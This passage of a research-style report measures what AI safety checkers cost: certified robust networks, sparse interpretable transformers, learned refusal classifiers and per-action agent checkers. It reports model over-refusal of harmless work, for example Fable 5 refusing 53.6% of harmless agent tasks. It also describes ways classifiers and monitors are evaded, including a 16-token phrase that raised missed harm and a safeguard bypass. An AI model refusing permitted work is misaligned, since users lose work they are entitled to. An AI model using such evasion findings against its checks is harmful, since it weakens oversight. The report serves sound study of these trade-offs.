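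Some designers avoid the search by controlling how sensitive the network is. A network has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $L \times d$. Suppose the network gives its chosen answer a score that is $M$ higher than that of the runner-up. The answer then can't change while the input stays within a distance of

$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

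The network calculates $M$ anyway, so the guarantee takes one ordinary pass and adds almost no overhead.

A loose bound on $L$ makes the certified distance smaller than it needs to be. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the constants of all the layers. If ten layers have a constant of 2 each, the product is 1,024, even if the network's true constant is far smaller, and the certified distance shrinks in proportion. Designers therefore force every layer to have a constant of 1. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one image and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 was certifiably stable on the same image out to about 0.24. However, a network constrained this way can no longer react sharply to small differences, including the ones that matter.

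In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. They certified images at a distance of 36/255, which is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a small CIFAR image by about two-thirds of a level each. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network both classifies correctly and can certify at that distance.

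| Image test | Stable network, ordinary accuracy | Stable network, certified accuracy | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | about 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | about 81% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 41.2% | about 76% |

The last column gives rounded figures for standard designs from 2015 and 2016, a Wide ResNet for the two CIFAR tests and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. If anything, this comparison favors the stable networks, because they had extra computer-generated training images for the CIFAR tests and the one for ImageNet has roughly 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Newer unrestricted networks, trained on much more data, exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and reach about 91% on ImageNet.

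The restriction lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly on the ten-class test, but much more when there are more classes. An agent that could act only on certified answers would get 41.2% of the ImageNet pictures right, and it would also act on any wrong answers that were stable. Accuracy falls further when the guarantee must cover a larger distance. For a distance of 1, about seven times as far, Hu and colleagues report 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy.

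These figures are improving. An earlier design had a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet at the smaller distance, and Hu and colleagues' networks kept improving as they grew. More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which certified accuracy rose by about 5% each time the training set doubled.

### Lost by the network or lost by the checker

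An image can fail certification because the network's answer really is unstable, or because the checker couldn't prove that it is stable. Only the second is a false rejection. *LiST* (2026) gives a way to limit how many there can be. Certified accuracy can't be higher than the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best available attacks can't be lower:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

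False rejections must fit in the gap between the first figure and the last.

Ladner and colleagues describe a test that narrows this gap, using networks trained to be certifiable and giving the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 8,354 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifier proved 6,604 of these answers stable against changes of up to 2 levels in every colour value, and it ran out of time on 658. If the time-outs were all on correctly classified images, the remaining 1,092 answers must have been unstable. So at most 658 were false rejections, and most of the loss came from the network itself.

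A wider version of the same network classified 8,537 images correctly. The verifier proved only 6,028 of its answers stable and ran out of time on 1,433. If most of those 1,433 were stable, the wider network was more accurate than the narrower one and about as robust, but an agent restricted to certified computation would still have to choose the narrower one. This is a small example of a loss that could become serious at larger scales, when more capable networks are also harder to check.

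Requiring proof can also reduce accuracy much more than requiring resistance to known attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the best uncertified defence for CIFAR-10 withstands attacks on 74% of images. In the standard test for such defences, attackers may change every colour value by up to 8 levels. For changes of that size, the best certified accuracy in Ladner and colleagues' test was 35.5%. The networks differ, and the 74% would fall if somebody found better attacks, so the gap of 38 points only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost by requiring proof.

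Language models are hard to certify mainly because of their network design. In a transformer, the *attention* layers set how much each word affects the others, and those strengths depend on the input. As a result, there is no fixed limit on how sensitive the layer's output is to changes in its input, which means it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that do have one, but according to Brau and colleagues nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for image networks. Hu and colleagues avoided attention and passed information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting it sideways. A rule that allowed only networks with strong stability certificates would currently exclude the design behind nearly all language models.

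A certificate of stability would also show little about harm. A stable network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit will make the same mistake for every similar picture, and each certificate will be valid. Certificates can also be wrong, because the theorems concern exact numbers and computers round them. Researchers who formally verified one certifier found that attackers could exploit such flaws in its original code. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust, even though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance.

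### Transformers with most of their connections removed

Ruling out harms other than instability would require knowing what a network is computing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make this easier in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

The researchers trained small models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every layer and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. They also set about three-quarters of the neurons' outputs to zero at each stage of the computation. With so few connections, training tends to produce neurons that each do one recognisable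 job.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a *circuit*, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting its training text.

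The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention layer then finds the mark and copies its kind to the place where the string ends.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused mistakes. Correctly predicting mistakes they had not yet seen is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness on long lists, so studying a sparse model may also reveal something about models that are too tangled to read.

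Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion when the numbers are scattered, as they are in a sparse model. Better software and training methods could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues think that even purpose-built chips could not make sparse models as efficient as ordinary ones, because moving scattered numbers around takes extra wiring.

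The method is also hard to scale. With the number of non-zero weights held fixed, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, but doubt that the method will ever produce a frontier model.

They also trained a sparse model and an ordinary one together with *bridges*, simple translators that convert the internal state of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. An agent could avoid most of the overhead of running a sparse model by running the ordinary one instead, but the evidence would be about the sparse model, and no certificate would cover the differences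 between the two.

### Running only the part that researchers can describe

In principle, an agent could run just the part of a network that somebody has described and approved. A *substitution test* estimates how much ability would be left. Researchers replace some of the model's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce as it runs, with the values that their description predicts. They then measure how much worse the model becomes. If $E$ is the average prediction error, one way to score the result is

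$$\text{share kept} = \frac{E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{described}}}{E_{\text{removed}} - E_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 1 if the description works as well as the original part, and 0 if it works no better than removing the part.

Gao and colleagues ran a few small tests of this sort. In the bracket-counting model, they suspected that one layer was merely amplifying a signal from an earlier layer. Removing the later layer's contribution to that signal raised the average error by 0.004 nats per token, where a nat is a standard unit of prediction error. Replacing it with a simple linear function of the earlier signal raised the error by 0.0007. The share kept is therefore

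$$\frac{0.004 - 0.0007}{0.004} \approx 83\%$$

Averages like these can hide a serious failure. An average increase of 0.0007 might come from an error of 7 nats on one token in 10,000, which makes the right continuation there about 1,100 times less likely, with no change anywhere else. If the agent's most valuable work depends on such rare steps, the description could fail at that work while keeping nearly all of the average performance.

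Substitution has done far more damage in a large model. In 2024 OpenAI researchers took the activations at one layer of GPT-4 and rebuilt them from a dictionary of 16 million learned features. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. All the other layers ran as normal, so describing the whole model this way would probably have reduced performance further. Many of the features had no clear meaning to a human reader. Newer methods may do better, but the result gives an idea of how much of a capable model's performance can depend on what the description leaves out.

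A good score doesn't prove the description is right, either. When Gao and colleagues isolated a circuit, they froze the rest of the model at its average values. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant part with any value it takes in normal use, and requires parts with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. The circuits don't fully pass this test. Some of what looked irrelevant must therefore affect the answer, so a checker could not safely ignore it.

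### From a readable circuit to a verdict

Even a perfect description of a circuit does not certify that the circuit is harmless. The quotation-mark circuit is easy to judge because closing a string correctly harms nobody. But suppose a larger model had a circuit that estimated what its reader already believed. The model could use that estimate to explain a drug's side effects clearly or to mislead the reader about them. The circuit would be the same in both cases, so the checker would also need a definition of harm and an account of how the rest of the model used the estimate. If the worry is mindcrime, a complete description of the circuit would still not settle whether running it involved any experience.

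Showing that a harm is absent also requires examining much more than one circuit. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only 9. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, and other parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. A certificate would have to cover all of these connections, because any of them might matter in some other task.

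Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, 10,000 similar circuits would take about 40 person-years, and a capable model might well have more. AI could probably do much of this work now, which would replace the labour with computing overhead. But if an AI also judged whether each circuit was harmless, the result would depend on a learned checker that can make mistakes. The factor of 100 to 1,000 is the estimated overhead of a model whose circuits are easier to read, and it doesn't include the work of analysing those circuits or deciding which may run.

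## Counting harmless requests refused by learned checkers

No prover can tell vaccine research from work towards a weapon, because nobody has defined the difference exactly. For harms like this, developers train a model on examples of harmful and harmless requests to score how likely each new request is to be harmful. Such a learned checker cannot prove that a request is harmless, but it works on ordinary language. Companies already use learned checkers at scale, and Anthropic runs them on every user request to its Fable models. The checkers' refusals give some idea of how much harmless work a cautious checker refuses when the harm has no exact definition.

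### Setting the threshold

The developer picks a threshold, and the system refuses every request that scores above it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the scores of the harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. The middle column of the table shows how many harmless requests the system refuses at five thresholds. The last column shows the same counts for a checker whose better information puts the centres four standard deviations apart.

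| Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Harmless requests refused with better information |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 13 | 0 |
| 50 | 225 | 0 |
| 16 | 1,571 | 13 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 225 |
| fewer than 1 | 8,329 | 1,571 |

Reading down a column, a stricter threshold cuts missed harmful requests from 16 to 2 but refuses 3,379 more harmless ones. If the system may miss only 2 harmful requests, better information cuts harmless refusals from 4,950 to 225, as shown across the row.

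A cleverer rule can't get the same improvement from the original information. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best rule depends on the *likelihood ratio*,

$$L(e) = \frac{P(e \mid \text{harmful})}{P(e \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where $e$ is everything the checker can observe about the request. The rule refuses a request when $L(e)$ is above a cutoff. For any given rate of missed harm, no other rule refuses a smaller share of harmless requests. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this result to checkers that approve or block an agent's actions. The best achievable combinations of missed harm and false rejection form a frontier, and combining several checkers can't beat it if they all use the same information.

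Each column of the table follows one frontier. In the middle column, the likelihood ratio is about 0.135 at the threshold that misses 2 harmful requests. Since harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a request at that threshold has about a 1 in 730 chance of being harmful. Refusing it makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 730 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

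Real checkers may do worse than their frontier, so better training can sometimes reduce refusals without any new information. Ray's experiments illustrate the benefits of both adding information and using it better. In each of 123 pairs, an agent took the same action after the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted source in the other. Without knowing the source, no checker could do better than guess. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher score in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 56.1%, so it had the information but mostly failed to use it.

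*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of information in a database, using fixed rules instead of learned scores. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed its tests and decides to publish it, but something changes before it can act. A failed test would make publication unsafe, while a new entry in an audit log would not. The researchers compared three checks, and none allowed an unsafe change under the conditions it was designed for. A check for any change in the system blocked the action after all 1,600 harmless changes. A check for changes to the relevant record blocked it after 80% of them. A check of the facts that made the action safe, such as the test result, never blocked it after a harmless change, but missed all five additional hazards that its designers had not listed.

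### Guarantees met by refusing everything

Developers can put a statistical limit on missed harm without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. They score a set of known harmful examples and set the refusal threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Ray shows that this guarantees a maximum average rate of missed harm, provided that future harmful requests resemble the examples. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless requests are refused, so a checker that refuses everything satisfies it.

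In Ray's main test, 23 checkers scored 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones. When the target was to miss at most 5% of the harm, the method set every checker to refuse everything. With a target of 10%, the small open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the harmful instructions and refused 78% of the harmless ones.

The 5% result doesn't show that the checkers were poor, because the sample was too small for any checker to pass. With $n$ harmful examples, the method can't certify a miss rate below

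$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

even if the checker catches every example. Each calibration used half of the 35 harmful instructions, which is 17 or 18, and $1/19$ is about 5.3%. The target only becomes reachable with 19 examples. An agent that takes many steps needs far more. If its total risk over 100 steps must stay below 5% and each step gets an equal share, the limit per step is 0.05%, and certifying that takes at least 1,999 harmful examples. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the risk in this way.

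The guarantee also fails if someone learns to write harmful requests that don't resemble the examples. Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the text that the checkers read. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of harm missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 checkers tested.

### How benchmarks count refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests that are harmless but look suspicious, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the first benchmark made for this purpose, has 250 handwritten requests. OR-Bench has 80,000 requests and compared 32 models. The models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of the harmless requests too.

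A refusal rate on harmless requests is hard to interpret without a matching rate on harmful ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests for *RefusalBench*. The requests in each set describe essentially the same task but have different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, to one from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, or to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, they gave each of the 141 requests to 19 models, five times per model. The share refused ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

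Each model's score is its refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses every dangerous target and no harmless ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. Its stricter refusals blocked more harmless work on this test without making it any better at catching the dangerous targets.

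These scores probably make models that refuse a lot look better than they are. Even the requests about dangerous targets describe legitimate research, such as making something that binds to a toxin, so refusing some of them may also be a mistake. Counting only refusals also misses the 15.8% of all responses in which the model helped but left out important parts of the answer.

*BioFirewall* (2026) has figures from August for three Claude models, which had to screen toxins and harmless biological sequences and sometimes refused to engage with the task:

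| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 45.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 69.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Haiku refused the fewest harmless sequences, but it also let every toxin through. Opus refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet and far fewer harmless sequences. Opus is therefore closer to the best achievable trade-off, and changing Sonnet's threshold might not close the gap. *BioFirewall* also warns that a refusal is a response to policy and doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard.

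### Fable 5's refusal rates

A single model can have very different refusal rates on different types of work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the safeguards affected about 8% of the tasks in its general index. In the model's safety report, Anthropic measured very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias.

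The highest refusal rate comes from a test of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks (53.6%) involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel. The benchmark was built to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. None of the 97 tasks contained an attack, but the researchers suspect that the model refused because it associated features of the test environment with attacks. They warn that the refusals may not occur in ordinary use, and they report the model's results both with and without the refusals.

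The number of refusals also doesn't equal the number of failures. Fable 5 completed about 67 of the 97 tasks in the ordinary setup, so if 52 were refused, at least about 22 must count as both refused and completed, perhaps because the model refused them only in some runs or setups. The figure of 52 is good evidence that a learned checker can wrongly refuse a whole class of harmless work, but it doesn't reliably show how often Fable 5 refuses harmless work in general.

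How much capability a refusal removes also depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5's safeguards usually send a blocked request to a weaker model, which answers instead. Developers who use the model through its programming interface get no answer unless they turn this fallback on. Suppose the safeguards block 8% of tasks, of which Fable would have completed 70% and the weaker model 60%. With the fallback, overall success drops by

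$$0.08 \times (70 - 60) = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

and without it by 5.6 points. A certified-only agent could limit its losses in a similar way, by falling back on a cruder method that its checker already approves.

### Refusals and overhead in deployed classifiers

Some refusals come from the model's own training and others from *classifiers*, separate learned checkers that watch the conversation. On RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the system Anthropic uses to deliver its models, not from the models' reasoning about each request.

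Anthropic has published figures for classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its overhead estimates on how much text each classifier has to read, calculated from the average lengths of 1,000 real exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a lower refusal rate of 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computing power needed.

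Most of the saving comes from using a cheap check to decide which conversations need an expensive one. In an intermediate version, every conversation went through a small classifier, which passed about 10% of them to a classifier about three times as expensive. If the larger one costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

units, less than half the cost of using the larger classifier every time. The final version makes the first check even cheaper by reusing numbers that the guarded model has already computed. It costs less than a fortieth as much as a single large classifier that reads every conversation in full.

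As far as the tests show, the final system refused fewer harmless requests without missing more harm. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it, and they found weaknesses less often than in any other version Cunningham and colleagues tested. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This is strong practical evidence, but it doesn't show that no such method exists.

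The 0.05% is also a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of conversations concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the classifiers would refuse 5% of them. Even at 0.05% per request, an agent that made 1,000 independent requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

Fable 5's safeguards are much stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests that could help either attackers or defenders, such as scans of public systems. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier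 that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. With the new classifier, the safeguards also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, but its biology safeguards have since become less restrictive. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful requests, listed harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Better training data probably helped the classifier separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, so a looser threshold may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches the requests it should, but gives no figure for missed harm, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better data and how much from a looser threshold.

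Fable 5.1, a later version, is better at cybersecurity, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. The company still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which suggests that the classifier had improved. However, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is *not intended* to block, so the count may leave out harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, even though these refusals also limit what an agent can do.

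### What carries over to a certified-only agent

The published refusal rates largely reflect how much inconvenience a company is willing to impose on its customers, so they don't estimate how much a sound checker would reject. Before testing the intermediate versions of their system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the main classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The low refusal rate was therefore partly a design choice, and the tests measured how much protection the system gave at about that rate. For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic accepted many more false rejections so that it could release the model sooner.

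Refusal is also a trained habit, which can change even when the danger stays the same. An approval that depends on how a model's general instructions are worded can't serve as a certificate. In a smaller test with 36 of the RefusalBench requests, Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions that come before each request. This changed the refusal rate by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from companies other than Anthropic.

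A developer also cannot make a learned checker sound by raising its threshold to the maximum, unless some scores are impossible for harmful requests. Ray proves that if harmful requests can receive any score that harmless ones do, a checker that relies on the score must refuse everything to avoid ever missing harm. In the table, even refusing 8,329 of 9,900 harmless requests leaves a small chance of missing a harmful one. This loss comes from the checker's limited information, so it would occur even for harms that a formal checker could decide exactly.

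Two lessons still apply to an agent that may run only certified computation. More informative evidence can reduce false rejections without letting more harm through, and a quick first check, like the one Yudkowsky hoped for, can save most of the computation that a slower check would use. But such an agent would need a first check that never clears anything harmful, and the small classifier in Anthropic's system may occasionally do so.

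Static tests, which score individual actions, also don't measure how an agent responds to being blocked. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks that contained attacks, with and without a learned checker. The checker cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 5 attacks succeeded only when the checker was present, because blocking one action changed what the agent tried next.

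Learned checkers have a more basic problem with mindcrime, because nobody can reliably label which computations have experiences. Training a checker and giving a statistical guarantee for it both require examples that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. A biologist can label a request for help with a toxin, but for mindcrime a developer would have no agreed examples from which to set the threshold.

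## Measuring what agents lose when every action is checked

An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so even rare false rejections can stop most long tasks unless the agent finds another way to do what the checker blocked. The loss depends on task length and how well the agent recovers, as well as on the checker's error rate.

### How small rejection rates compound

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, all of them harmless and necessary. At each step, the checker wrongly rejects the agent's action with probability $f$. After a rejection, the agent finds an acceptable alternative with probability $r$, the recovery rate. Each step then ends the task with probability $f(1-r)$, and the chance that the task survives all $n$ steps is

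$$\bigl(1 - f(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a false rejection rate of 1%, this gives:

| Recovery rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that recovers from nine in ten false rejections can take on tasks ten times as long as one that never recovers, with about the same failure rate. Halving the share of failed recoveries helps as much as halving the false rejection rate. This matters because a learned checker on Ray's frontier can reject harmless work less often only if it misses more harm or gets better information. Better recovery doesn't let more harm through a sound checker, but with a learned checker, every new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to get through.

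The formula assumes that steps are independent and that every task faces the same $f$. Without those assumptions, the average rejection rate is a poor guide to how many tasks survive. Suppose again that $f$ is 1%, tasks take 100 steps, and the agent never recovers. The formula gives the 37% in the table, but the share of tasks that survive can range from 0%, if the checker rejects exactly one action in every task, to 99%, if it rejects every action in 1% of tasks and none in the others.

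Real errors tend to cluster. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool misses a piece of private information the first time, it will miss it again, so the second run adds no protection. False rejections can cluster too. A checker that can't prove an action harmless will usually fail again when the agent resubmits it, so the agent has to try a different action to recover.

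Clustering also makes it harder for a checker to add up risk. In another example, an agent redacts a file that is 90% likely to be sensitive, merges it with one that is 20% likely to be sensitive, and sends out the result. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The chance of a leak is 27.2% if these events are independent and 30% under the worst possible correlation. A checker with a limit just below 30% would allow the message if it assumed independence and block it if it assumed the worst case. The worst-case calculation never understates the risk if the input probabilities are right, but it blocks some messages that are within the limit.

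Checks also reject some types of work far more often than others. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five formal rules to recordings of an agent's past work. The rules required an earlier approval for risky actions such as deleting a file, making a payment or sending data out. Of 123 harmless runs, 36 (29.3%) broke at least one rule. The share was 79.2% in banking and 11.1% in travel. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Much of the loss therefore came from missing evidence, and a system that recorded approvals could avoid it. These figures count runs that a checker would have interrupted. The number of tasks that would have failed is unknown, because nobody ran the agent again to see whether it recovered.

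### Rates from checkers already in use

Two companies have published figures for coding agents whose actions pass through a learned checker. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who have to approve too many requests stop paying close attention, so auto mode uses a classifier instead. According to the website gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. If an agent could never recover from a wrongly blocked action, the formula gives it a 67% chance of finishing 100 steps at the 0.4% rate and about one chance in 7,000 at the 8.5% rate.

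OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar reviewer that gives a reason when it rejects an action. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the rejections. With a false rejection rate of 0.4% and recovery from half of those rejections, an agent would finish 82% of 100-step tasks but only about 14% of 1,000-step tasks. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different companies' products and OpenAI's includes correct rejections.

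One customer's experience suggests the formula may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where roughly 10% of session transcripts included a denial. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely rejected, sessions of about 26 actions would produce that share. If the sessions were typically longer, either the denials clustered or the company's false rejection rate was lower.

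Designers can also reduce the number of actions that need review. According to OpenAI, most of Codex's actions run inside a sandbox without review, and the reviewer approves about 99% of the few that need it. The reviewer therefore rejects well below 1% of all actions. A certified-only agent could also run actions without review when a sandbox contains their possible harms, but its other actions would need a sound checker, which would probably reject much more than these classifiers do.

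### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct measurement of the effect of checking. It covers 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent had to change airline bookings or handle shop orders while following written rules. The study used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the basic version, the model acted directly. In the checked versions, the same model also wrote a plan before each action and then judged whether the action was acceptable. When it rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent tried again.

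The table compares the basic agent with the version whose checker had the written rules. A safe success is a task that the agent completed without breaking any rule.

| Model and domain | Success, unchecked → checked | Safe success, unchecked → checked | Tokens, checked ÷ unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 |
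| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 |

Checking barely changed overall success. The largest drop, 3.4 points, is within the variation between runs. Safe success was already at or near zero without a checker, so checking didn't cause its low level afterwards. The models often made up customer or order numbers instead of looking them up, and a checker that only read the text had trouble telling where a number came from. It caught up to 94% of the rule-breaking proposals, but a single one that got through made the whole task unsafe.

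The study is better evidence of overhead, though checking did not account for all of the extra tokens. The checked agent also had a planner, so it made at least three model calls for each turn of the conversation, while the unchecked agent made one. Each call also processed a longer record, so token use grew faster than the number of calls. A fairer comparison would give the unchecked agent a planner too.

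With the rule-based checker, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 21% of the airline conversations that included an intervention, and GLM-4-9B in about 6% of the retail ones. These rates can't be used as $r$ in the formula, because the models usually failed without any intervention too. Across all the checked conversations, the success rate was 21.3% when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the only problem was a rejection, a ratio of 88%. When a tool had returned an error, the success rate was 13.1% without a rejection and 7.7% with one, a ratio of 59%. These ratios are crude, since the conversations with rejections may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that most tasks with a real chance of success survived a rejection.

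More attempts would probably not have helped. After over 95% of rejections, the checker accepted the agent's next proposal. In 28 conversations, the checker rejected three proposals in a row, for the same reason each time, and the system then let the third one through. An agent restricted to certified computation could not have that exception, but only one more task would have failed without it.

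*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agent checking. It gives the evidence for the verifier tax its lowest rating because that evidence comes from one study of one type of task. It also suggests that recovery might be poor because models rarely see a blocked action during training, so each block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, training agents on blocked actions should raise $r$.

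A checker can also do some of the recovery itself. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is writing it. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the score for useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The rules in that test were precise and covered a narrow field, but the result shows that checking every action need not reduce performance when the checker can supply an acceptable alternative.

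### Planning without seeing the data

Some agents need fewer separate verdicts because they fix their plan in advance. In CaMeL, a planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a program containing every step the agent may take. It never receives the data that the tools return. A second model processes that data, for instance by summarising a document, but can't add steps. The data may determine which branch of the program runs, but only among those the planner wrote. This guarantees that untrusted data can't give the agent new instructions, but not that the planned steps are harmless.

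Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this guarantee on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, in which a lead agent delegated work to four specialist agents. The guarantee lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies an average of about 27 points for the other three. With so few tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so comparisons between individual models are rough. A stricter version, which also protected the messages between agents, lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

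On a second set of tasks, the two strongest models again lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Fable 5's refusals make its score harder to interpret.

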